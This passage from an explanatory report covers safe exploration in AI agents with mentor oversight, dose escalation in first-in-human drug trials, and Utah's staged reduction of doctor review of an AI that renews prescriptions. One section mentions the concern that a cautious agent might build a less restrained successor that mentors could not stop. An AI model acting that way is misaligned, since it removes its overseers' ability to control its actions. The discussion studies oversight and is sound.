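*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the learner either runs an existing policy, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, or abstains and gets 0. It knows that the policy works for one familiar kind of input, and it knows a limit, L, on how fast results can change with distance from that kind of input.

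Ordinary algorithms try every option at least once, and if extreme inputs are common enough, that first careless trial can have an infinite expected loss. Caution also has limits when every input is very far from the familiar one, because the learner can't find out whether acting would be beneficial without risking a catastrophe, and it learns nothing by abstaining.

The algorithm acts only within a distance of ln T from the familiar input, and stops acting in any small region where the results are clearly bad. For T = one million rounds, that distance is about 14, so the loss from a single mistake is at most about 14 × L. The learner accepts such losses in order to learn. For any fixed distribution of inputs, its average regret approaches zero, although slowly when there are many features.

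The method works only if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a drone in flight.

### Treating novelty as a threat

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to agents that consider every computable world. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive −P, where P is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If P is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −P forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

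The safety proof reverses the argument about the ledge. For any event that has never happened, there is a computable world in which its first occurrence gives the agent a reward of −P forever. The simpler the event is to describe, the more probable the agent considers that world. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, if P is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event until a mentor has caused it. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this result also covers the agent's choices when it is not exploring.

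The required P doubles with each extra bit in the event's shortest description. For a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe, P would have to be around 10³⁰ times an unknown constant. The theorem's limit on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to P, so it would allow an enormous number of handovers.

The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn from them, and its average performance eventually matches or beats the best mentor's. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem would leave mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

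No computer can run this agent exactly. It also avoids harmless novelty, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor that lacks the same restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Whether the worst case overstates the danger

The theorem about curiosity applies to agents that can't rule out any computable world, but an engineer building a warehouse robot can rule out one where the fourth collision with a shelf brings endless reward. The impossibility result for asking for help depends on a mentor whose correct action flips at random thousands of times across the range of inputs, which few real experts resemble. These proofs show that a learner needs some prior knowledge or help, but they don't show that typical environments are nearly as hostile as the ones they assume.

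Guarding against the worst case can also worsen performance in relatively safe settings. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares two kinds of agent in simulated worlds that may be safe or risky. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to the world being risky. The other agent assigns no such probability and picks the action with the best guaranteed result. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent had the right probability, the two behaved almost identically. In a relatively safe setting, the worst-case agent had substantially higher regret.

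Designers can also make the world less dangerous while the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to arrange things so that a child might break an arm but not a neck. By the time the parents step back, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

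## First-in-human drug trials: raising the dose in steps

Nobody has taken a new drug before its first human trial, so nobody can advise on the first dose from experience. The trial team has to infer a starting dose from animal and laboratory tests, give it to a few people and then raise it in steps. Medicine has the oldest formal rules for this kind of exploration, and regulators rewrote them after disastrous trials in London in 2006 and Rennes in 2016.

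### Choosing the first dose

Toxicologists look for the highest dose that does animals no visible harm, called the *no observed adverse effect level* (NOAEL). They convert it to a human dose and divide by a safety factor.

BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial, shows how this works. *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), the expert inquiry into the Rennes trial for the French medicines agency ANSM, gives the highest dose that caused no observed harm in rats over three months (the NOAEL) as 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. The standard US conversion multiplies a rat's dose per kilogram by 0.16 to get the equivalent human dose. For a 60 kg person that gives 10 × 0.16 × 60 = 96 mg, which matches the committee's figure. The usual tenfold safety factor would then allow a first dose of 9.6 mg.

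The other approach starts from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, the *minimal anticipated biological effect level* (MABEL), which researchers estimate partly from tests on human cells. The two methods can give very different starting doses. In the Rennes trial, the animal rule would have allowed a first dose of 9.6 mg, nearly twice the 5 mg that blocked almost all of the activity of the enzyme the drug was aimed at. The trial started at 0.25 mg, which still blocked about half of it.

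The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), its current guidance for early trials, recommends giving healthy volunteers a starting dose below the one expected to be active, unless there is a robust scientific case for a higher one. The safety factor should reflect how new the drug is, whether its effects are irreversible and how steeply they rise with dose.

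### One person, then a small group

Each dose goes to a small group, or *cohort*. In Rennes, six volunteers in each cohort took the drug and two took a placebo. Small cohorts limit how many people a bad dose can harm, but they provide little evidence that a dose is safe. After six people take a dose without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm at that dose is still 39%. Most of the confidence in the next dose therefore comes from its similarity to the last one, as it does when SafeOpt certifies a new spinal stimulation pattern.

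The guideline also recommends *sentinel dosing*, in which one person takes the drug before the rest of the cohort. This limits the harm to one person instead of six if the dose harms everyone who takes it, but it achieves little if the dose harms one person in ten, because the first volunteer will probably be fine. The wait before dosing the others must also be longer than the harm takes to appear.

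The team writes its *stopping rules* before the trial, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a warning sign. For healthy volunteers, the EMA guideline's minimum is to stop dosing after one serious reaction that the drug might have caused, or after two severe but non-serious ones in the same cohort. The team may not repeat a dose that triggered a rule. The guideline also suggests a slow infusion instead of a rapid injection so that doctors can stop partway, which is about as close as a drug trial gets to a robot's fallback.

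### The 3+3 design

In cancer trials, researchers have traditionally looked for the *maximum tolerated dose*, the highest dose with an acceptable rate of severe side effects. The classic method is the 3+3 design.

1. Three patients take a dose.
2. If none has a severe toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up.
3. If one does, three more patients take the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of them has a severe toxicity.
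4. If two or more patients at a dose have severe toxicities, the dose is too high, and the trial usually recommends the one below.

If the true rate of severe toxicity is p, the chance of moving up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance of 0 in 3, and the second is the chance of 1 in 3 followed by 0 in 3.

| True rate of severe toxicity | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
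| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

At a dose that severely harms 30% of patients, the trial is about as likely to raise the dose as to stop, because six patients are too few to tell a 30% toxicity rate from a 10% rate. If the trial instead treats 12 patients at each dose and moves up after two or fewer toxicities, its chance of moving past a dose with a 30% rate falls to 25%, while its chance of moving past one with a 10% rate is still 89%. But this exposes more people at every step.

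The errors also add up over a whole trial. Suppose five doses have true toxicity rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and doctors want the dose with the 30% rate. The 3+3 design recommends that dose in only 26% of trials. It stops at a lower dose in 69% and recommends the 50% dose in 5%. Much of its reputation for safety comes from stopping too early, which leaves later patients with a weaker treatment.

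### Two rules that use a model

The 3+3 design uses only the results at the current dose. The *continual reassessment method*, introduced in 1990, uses all the results so far to estimate how toxicity rises with dose. It then gives the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a target, such as 30%.

A simplified version has only three candidate curves, which are initially equally probable. Suppose none of the three patients at dose 1 or the three at dose 2 has a severe toxicity, but one of the three at dose 3 does. Under the medium curve in the table, the probability of these results is 0.95³ × 0.9³ × 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or 24%. It is 20% under the gentle curve and 16% under the steep one. Dividing each percentage by their total gives the updated probabilities in the last column.

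| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Medium | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Steep | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 27% |
| Weighted average | 5% | 11% | 19% | 32% | 49% | |

The continual reassessment method moves up to dose 4, because 32% is the closest average to the target.

*Escalation with overdose control* uses the same model but limits the probability that the next dose is too toxic, often to 25%. Dose 4 exceeds the 30% target only if the steep curve is right, which has a probability of 27%. The next three patients therefore get dose 3 again, as they would under the 3+3 design. If none of them has a severe toxicity, the probability of the steep curve drops to 18% and the trial can move to dose 4. Repeating dose 3 spares the next three patients about 0.4 severe toxicities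 on average, but slows the trial.

This example is small enough to calculate how a whole trial would turn out. The 3+3 design uses about 15 patients on average when the medium curve is true, so the continual reassessment method is also given 15 patients for the comparison. They are treated in groups of three, starting at dose 1 and never skipping a dose.

| True toxicity of doses 1 to 5 | Design | Recommends the 30% dose | Recommends a higher dose |
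|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% | 3+3 | 26% | 5% |
| | Continual reassessment | 66% | 4% |
| 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80% | 3+3 | 29% | 6% |
| | Continual reassessment | 0% | 100% |

When the true curve is on the list, the model finds the right dose two and a half times as often without recommending dangerous doses more often. But if the drug is more toxic than any curve on the list predicts, the model always recommends a dose that severely harms at least half of patients. No curve on the list puts the risk of severe harm at dose 3 above 30%, so the model can't lower its recommendation to dose 2, however many patients are harmed. Overdose control with the same list has the same flaw.

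Real trials would rarely go this wrong, because they use a continuous range of curves and add separate safety stops. But the example shows the risk in having to choose the range before seeing the data that would show whether it is wide enough, as with SafeOpt's complexity bound.

### TGN1412: the first dose was too high

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. The company TeGenero hoped to use it to adjust the immune system. On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers at Northwick Park Hospital in London received it and two received a placebo (The Scientist, *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*).

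The dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram, 1/500 of the dose monkeys had tolerated. Doctors started a new infusion about every ten minutes. Within about 90 minutes of receiving the drug, the volunteers developed a *cytokine storm*, in which immune cells flood the body with inflammatory signals. All six had received the full dose before anyone could see how serious it was. All six suffered multiple organ failure (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). They survived, but surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes (Wilkinson, 2006, *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*).

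The government asked Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to lead an inquiry. His group found no evidence of contamination or any other outside cause. *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, a report on the inquiry's interim findings, explains that the drug had acted on its intended target. The assumption that monkeys would react as people do was wrong. Later research found that the equivalent immune cells in those monkeys lack the receptor that TGN1412 stimulates. Later calculations suggested that the first dose, which had looked tiny by the animal rule, had occupied about 90% of the volunteers' receptors.

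Standard laboratory tests had also missed the danger. *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that investigators eventually recreated the storm in human cells, but only in tests on a fixed surface, which resemble conditions inside the body's organs.

A wait of a few hours after the first infusion would probably have limited the injuries to one person. Duff's group recommended such a wait for higher-risk drugs. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group also thought it might be better to test drugs affecting the immune system in patients with the disease before healthy people. In the first version of its guideline, issued in 2007, the EMA singled out high-risk drugs for extra precautions, including a first dose based on MABEL.

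### BIA 10-2474: the dose rose too far

BIA 10-2474 did not count as high-risk under the 2007 guideline. It was a small molecule that blocked the enzyme FAAH, and companies had already developed about ten others like it without similar harm. Bial had tested it in four animal species, and the ANSM committee later found nothing in those results that should have prevented a human trial.

Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, ran the trial. It gave single doses of up to 100 mg to 48 people, then gave successive cohorts 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg a day for ten days. Nobody had a serious reaction. On 6 January 2016 a cohort began taking 50 mg a day.

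One volunteer went to hospital seriously ill on the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose. The other five took their sixth dose at eight the next morning. Biotrial did not yet believe the drug could be responsible and did not wait for the results of a brain scan. It stopped the trial later that day. The first volunteer was brain-dead three days after the symptoms began. Four others developed headaches and, in some cases, problems with coordination, memory or consciousness, and two of them still had symptoms when they left hospital. The sixth volunteer had no specific symptoms.

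By then 84 people in earlier parts of the trial had taken the drug without serious harm. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of such harm at 3.6%, but none of the 84 had taken 50 mg a day for five days. The injured volunteers had taken 250 to 300 mg in total, while no one before them had taken more than 200 mg. Testing a single dose of 100 mg had revealed little about the safety of repeated doses, because harm probably depended on how much of the drug built up in the brain.

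Several features of the protocol made this hard to notice in time.

- **The steps got bigger.** Earlier doses had doubled, but the last step multiplied the dose by 2.5. The committee thought that common sense favoured smaller steps near the top.
- **The data lagged.** When the 50 mg cohort started, the latest measurements of drug levels in the blood came from the 10 mg cohort. Higher doses were staying in the body disproportionately long, but the team had almost no chance to adjust for it.
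- **The ceiling came from animals.** The plan went up to 100 mg, although 5 mg nearly blocked the enzyme in people. More of the drug could add no benefit through that enzyme, but it could affect others.

The drug was also unusually imprecise. It started to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to block FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar Pfizer drug. The committee considered binding to other brain proteins the most likely cause of the toxicity but could not identify the exact mechanism. According to CenterWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later concluded that the toxicity did not extend to other FAAH blockers.

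### What Europe changed

The EMA's revised guideline took effect in February 2018. The main differences from the Rennes protocol are these:

| | Rennes protocol | 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each repeated-dose cohort | Everyone at once | One person on the drug first, perhaps alongside one on placebo |
| Data used to choose the next dose | Blood levels from two doses below | Results from the cohort just before |
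| Stopping the trial | Severe intolerance in 4 of 8 volunteers | One serious reaction that the drug may have caused, among other triggers |
| Highest exposure | About 20 times the dose that nearly blocked the enzyme | Normally within the range where the drug has its effect |
| Measure of exposure | Average of a cohort | Highest level in any individual |

The stricter stopping rule still depends on someone deciding that the drug may be the cause. Biotrial initially decided otherwise, so the new wording alone might not have prevented the sixth dose. Sentinel dosing would also have failed if the other volunteers had waited only a day or two, since the first symptoms appeared on the fifth day. The guideline leaves the length of the wait to the trial's designers, who must base it on how the drug behaves and how uncertain they are.

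It also allows exceptions, including escalation with reduced data on drug levels in some cases. Safety data may not be delayed.

### Who may be exposed to how much harm

Cancer trials often aim for a dose that causes severe toxicity in 20% to 30% of patients. A trial in healthy volunteers would stop long before that. The EMA calls the search for a maximum tolerated dose inappropriate in healthy people, but it allows patients with advanced cancer to receive doses higher than any given to animals if there is a good justification.

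The break-even limit on the chance of harm rises with what the person stands to gain, which helps explain the difference between cancer patients and healthy volunteers. A patient with advanced cancer and no remaining treatment may gain months or years, and doctors can treat most of the toxicities. Too low a dose may also waste the patient's last chance. A healthy volunteer gains nothing medically, so the limit is zero. Any risk has to be justified by something else, such as payment, the benefit to future patients or the volunteer's free consent.

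The argument for cancer trials depends on patients having a realistic chance of benefit. Horstmann and colleagues (2005) reviewed 460 early cancer trials sponsored by the US government and found that tumours responded in about 11% of patients, while side effects killed about 0.5%. Critics worry that many patients join because they mistake research for treatment, a problem known as the *therapeutic misconception*. The first patients are also less likely to benefit, because their doses are probably too low to work. Defenders answer that a dying patient who understands these odds may still reasonably want to try, and that keeping the patient out of the trial would not protect them from the cancer.

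A newer objection concerns the goal of finding the maximum tolerated dose. FDA (2023) explained in a notice on cancer dosing that this goal comes from older drugs that kill cells directly. Friends of Cancer Research's *Background on dose-finding in oncology* argues that the goal generally no longer suits targeted drugs, and that trials designed to find it test too few patients at each dose and watch them too briefly. If a lower dose works just as well, the patient gains nothing from the extra toxicity, and the argument from expected benefit no longer supports the higher dose.

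The dispute over using healthy volunteers is mostly about consent. Critics argue that payment can lead poorer people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Defenders usually reply that adults may take paid risks in many jobs, and that banning payment would leave poorer people with fewer options.

Consent also presupposes that the trial has a purpose. In one pain test in mice, BIA 10-2474 reduced the animals' reaction by 41% at its highest dose, compared with 76% for an existing drug, gabapentin. Bial left the gabapentin result out of its brochure for investigators. Bernard Bégaud, who chaired the French committee, told reporters that a medicine should at least have "the chance of serving some purpose" (Medical Xpress, 2016). Bial welcomed the committee's finding that nobody had broken existing rules, but the committee meant that finding as a criticism of the rules.

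Volunteers also need to hear about new dangers. In a separate inquiry, French government inspectors criticised Biotrial for not telling the other five volunteers, before their sixth dose, that a member of their group was in hospital. The five therefore had no chance to reconsider their consent. Under the 2017 guideline, participants should hear of severe or serious reactions before the next planned dose.

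### Newer guidance on models and speed

Regulators are becoming more open to designs that change as results arrive. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from ICH, the body that coordinates drug rules internationally, covers preplanned changes to the later trials that confirm whether a treatment works. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies objected to having to justify an adaptive design, which they said took more effort than justifying an ordinary one.

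FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in January, also concentrates on confirmatory trials. Its short passage on cancer dosing lists the continual reassessment method among the designs that may reach the maximum tolerated dose sooner or reduce toxicity, but adds that other ways of choosing a dose may be better for modern targeted drugs than looking for that maximum. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists advance evaluation of a design's *operating characteristics*, such as how often it reaches a wrong conclusion, among the FDA's core expectations for Bayesian trials in general. For a dose-finding trial, this evaluation should include drugs more toxic than the designers expect, since the three-curve example failed in that case.

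In June 2026 the US government launched Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to speed up drug trials. Fierce Biotech reported that officials hope to cut 6 to 12 months from the first phase of testing, but Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) cautions that the time saved by the programme's fast-track pilot is so far only a policy goal. The programme includes draft guidance on using computer models of the body to estimate MABEL. The FDA presents this guidance as part of a move away from animal-based methods, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*.

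In both disasters, animal tests failed to predict the human response, which supports the case for relying less on them. But a computer model of TGN1412 based on the original laboratory tests would have had no data on the cytokine storm, because the reaction appeared only after investigators changed how they ran the tests. Until a model has a record of correctly predicting human reactions to unfamiliar drugs, investigators still need to give the first volunteer a low dose and wait long enough before dosing the second.

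## AI prescription renewals in Utah: removing the doctor's check in stages

In January 2026 Utah began a programme that reduces supervision of an AI system as evidence comes in, much as a first-in-human trial raises the dose. The system, built by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for $4 each. Under the plan, doctors at first check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then check every renewal after it has gone there, and finally check only a sample.

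Utah law lets the state suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 even though its title includes the word "Draft".

### Which drugs the AI may renew

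The agreement lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI can authorize another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

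Some descriptions of what the list excludes are inaccurate. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, on the legal site JD Supra, reports that the list excludes drugs for pain management, but ibuprofen, naproxen and ketorolac are on it. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, said that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that patients need blood tests to take either safely.

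### When a request goes to a doctor

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares the photo with Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal.

The case goes to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is too complex or suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. If the AI can't match the patient to the prescription, it rejects the request.

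These safeguards work only for problems that appear in the pharmacy record or that the patient mentions. A patient may not know, for example, that their kidneys are failing. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, noted that public materials don't show that the AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that its rules can't escalate a case based on data it doesn't have.

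### Three stages of review

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review of the AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | All, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10%, afterwards |

According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and several other accounts, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed agreement instead sets a total of 250 patients across all classes. With nine classes on the list, that is 250 checks instead of 2,250, or about 1.3 patients per drug. A drug that makes up 0.5% of renewals has a 29% chance of not coming up in the first stage.

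The agreement doesn't set a pass mark for moving to the next stage. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the AI must show "consistent safety" first, which leaves the decision to officials. Utah did set pass marks for a similar programme in which Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

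Those pass marks allow at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second. An AI that doctors disagree with 3% of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second. But by the time it failed the second test, patients would already have received the prescriptions, including about 30 that a doctor would not have approved.

### What 250 clean reviews would prove

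If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 1.2%. At 50,000 renewals, that rate would mean 600 serious errors. If they also found none in the second stage, the bound would fall to 0.24%, or 120 errors. The true number could be far lower, but the reviews alone could not show that.

The next table gives the chance that the reviews would include at least one serious error.

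| True rate of serious error | Chance of one in the first 250 | Chance of one in the first 1,250 | Expected errors in 50,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Nearly 100% | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 12% | 5 |

Rare drug interactions belong in the bottom rows because they require an unusual combination of medicines and often a particular weakness in the patient. The third stage might not catch them either. If the AI makes 10 serious errors among 10,000 renewals in a month, a 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing them all, and a 5% sample has a 60% chance.

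The table also assumes that the doctor recognizes every error, but some harm develops too slowly to be noticed at renewal. Lisinopril and spironolactone, both on the list, can raise blood potassium when taken together. A patient may feel well until the level is high enough to disturb the heartbeat. A doctor with the same record as the AI and no blood test would probably approve the renewal too. Agreement between doctors and the AI measures whether they make the same decision from the same information, which may not be enough for either to detect the harm.

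### Results up to late 2026

Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarizes. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern.

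An agreement rate of 97% would fail Legion's first test if both companies measure agreement the same way. If doctors reviewed 600 renewals, 13 safety flags would be a rate of 2.2%, or about 1,100 flags in 50,000 renewals. A flag doesn't mean a patient was harmed. In the first stage the doctor can stop the prescription, so the rate matters much more once doctors review decisions only afterwards.

The programme has moved through the stages more slowly than the agreement permits. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still checking every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The data also show why the definition of a "processed" patient matters. By September, the programme would probably have passed the 1,250 mark if every request counted, but it would have been less than halfway there if only renewals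 that the AI completed counted.

According to the Office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside security team tested the system and found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage", meaning deliberate attempts to trick the AI. The Office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. Reviews of ordinary requests can't test for these vulnerabilities, since honest patients don't try to trick the system.

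The same page, written about three months after the launch, says the Office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarizes a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who found no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun a review by ten volunteer clinicians.

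### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that doctors were still approving every renewal. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

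The Office mainly replies that ordinary renewals are not checked very carefully either. Covering doctors often approve refills without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, using only the pharmacy's records. Refusing renewals also does harm. The Office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with 125,000 US deaths a year, and another that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

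This is a fair comparison for a single renewal, but the Office concedes that it is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. A patient's history also matters most for the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles. A program repeats the same mistake with every similar patient, whereas one careless doctor affects only that doctor's patients. The estimate of deaths helps the state's case only if the service reaches people who would otherwise stop taking their medicine, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

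The Office considered requiring access to a patient's full medical record or a free video visit, but decided that this would shut out many of the people the programme is meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic offer both and record why patients decline. It also proposed several stricter rules:

- Remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and other drugs of its type.
- Ask about bleeding before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and require current laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor. (Ticagrelor, another antiplatelet drug on the list, does not appear in the proposal.)
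- Require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

All of these drugs were on the original list, which several clinical experts had reviewed before the launch. The proposals came from clinicians' objections rather than an injury, so outside critics identified risks that a few hundred problem-free renewals would probably not have revealed.

Counted from its signature dates, the agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026, and the company could ask for one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running in November, which suggests an extension, unless the state counts the year from the January launch. Utah has meanwhile approved more medical AI programmes. Vaidya (2026) reported three new ones in October in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

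### Who is liable

Patients keep their usual right to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the state offices involved. The state agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI approved. For these renewals, that largely removes the risk of losing a licence, which normally deters doctors from renewing a drug wrongly.

Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4, so the cap would nearly always be $200. In May the Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The JAMA Internal Medicine article, published in August, still reported a cap on damages and a requirement to settle disputes by individual arbitration. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance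 for its AI, but Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet settled who is liable in such cases.

### Why a first prescription is harder

A renewal involves little exploration, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has taken it, usually for months. The AI only has to judge whether anything important has changed. But letting the AI decide without a doctor is new, and nobody has shown how well it does this.

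With a first prescription, the diagnosis may be wrong, and nobody knows how the patient will react to the drug. A serious allergy may appear with the first dose. In October, Utah nevertheless approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A good record with renewals would be weak evidence for such a system, because renewals don't test diagnosis.

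A prescription that the AI keeps renewing can become unsafe if the patient's tolerance of the drug falls. SafeOpt carries the same risk because its safety certificates never expire. In Utah, the limit on renewals before a visit works as an expiry date for the prescription.

### Approving changes in advance

The 250 reviews test one version of the software. Doctronic's proposal includes using clinical outcomes to retrain the AI and regularly updating its safety settings. A new version might handle blood pressure drugs better and blood thinners worse, but the agreement doesn't require the review count to restart after an update.

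The FDA has a procedure for this problem, the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress authorized these plans for medical devices in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The maker submits the plan along with the device. It has three parts:

1. A description of each change the maker expects to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing the change, including the data, the retraining method and the score the new version must reach.
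3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose software for detecting pneumonia on X-rays finds 90% of cases. The plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 90% on a separate set of test images and raises no more false alarms. A version that passes can go to hospitals without another FDA application, unless it does something outside the plan, such as looking for cancer.

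A device can therefore keep learning in use. The guidance allows automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, as long as the maker has specified the changes and how it will test them. Open-ended learning would not qualify, because nobody can write a test for an unspecified change. A plan covers changes to the software and does not permit it to experiment on patients with unproven treatments.

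Utah's stages test whether the AI needs a doctor's approval, while the FDA's plans test whether a new version is as good as the old one. A system that acts alone and changes over time needs both kinds of test. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

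### Learning treatments from old records

A medical AI can also look for better treatments without experimenting on anyone, by studying what happened to past patients. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat this fall with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

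The team used records of about 17,000 intensive care stays. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, with a dosing decision every four hours. Survival scored 100 points and death scored minus 100, and the algorithm calculated which doses gave the highest expected score. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In a separate set of about 79,000 stays, death rates were lowest when the doctors' doses matched the algorithm's recommendations.

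That result is weaker than it sounds. Patients with mild sepsis need little treatment and usually survive. If the AI and the doctors both recommend low doses for them, patients whose doses match the AI's advice will survive more often, even if its advice for severe cases is poor.

Estimates are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely chose. Suppose 1,000 patients are in similar condition. The usual dose is given to 990 of them, and 30% of those die. The other ten get an unusual dose and two die. The unusual dose appears better, with a 20% death rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, compared with 27% to 33% for the usual dose. An algorithm that searches thousands of combinations for the best result will tend to pick rare treatments that happened to go well.

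The ten patients may also have differed in ways the records don't show. Perhaps their doctors noticed they were recovering and gave them less. More records would narrow the interval but not remove this bias.

Sequences of decisions make the shortage of data worse. To estimate how a new policy would have performed, researchers give each past patient a weight,

w = product over all decisions of (chance that the AI would choose the dose given) / (chance that doctors would choose it).

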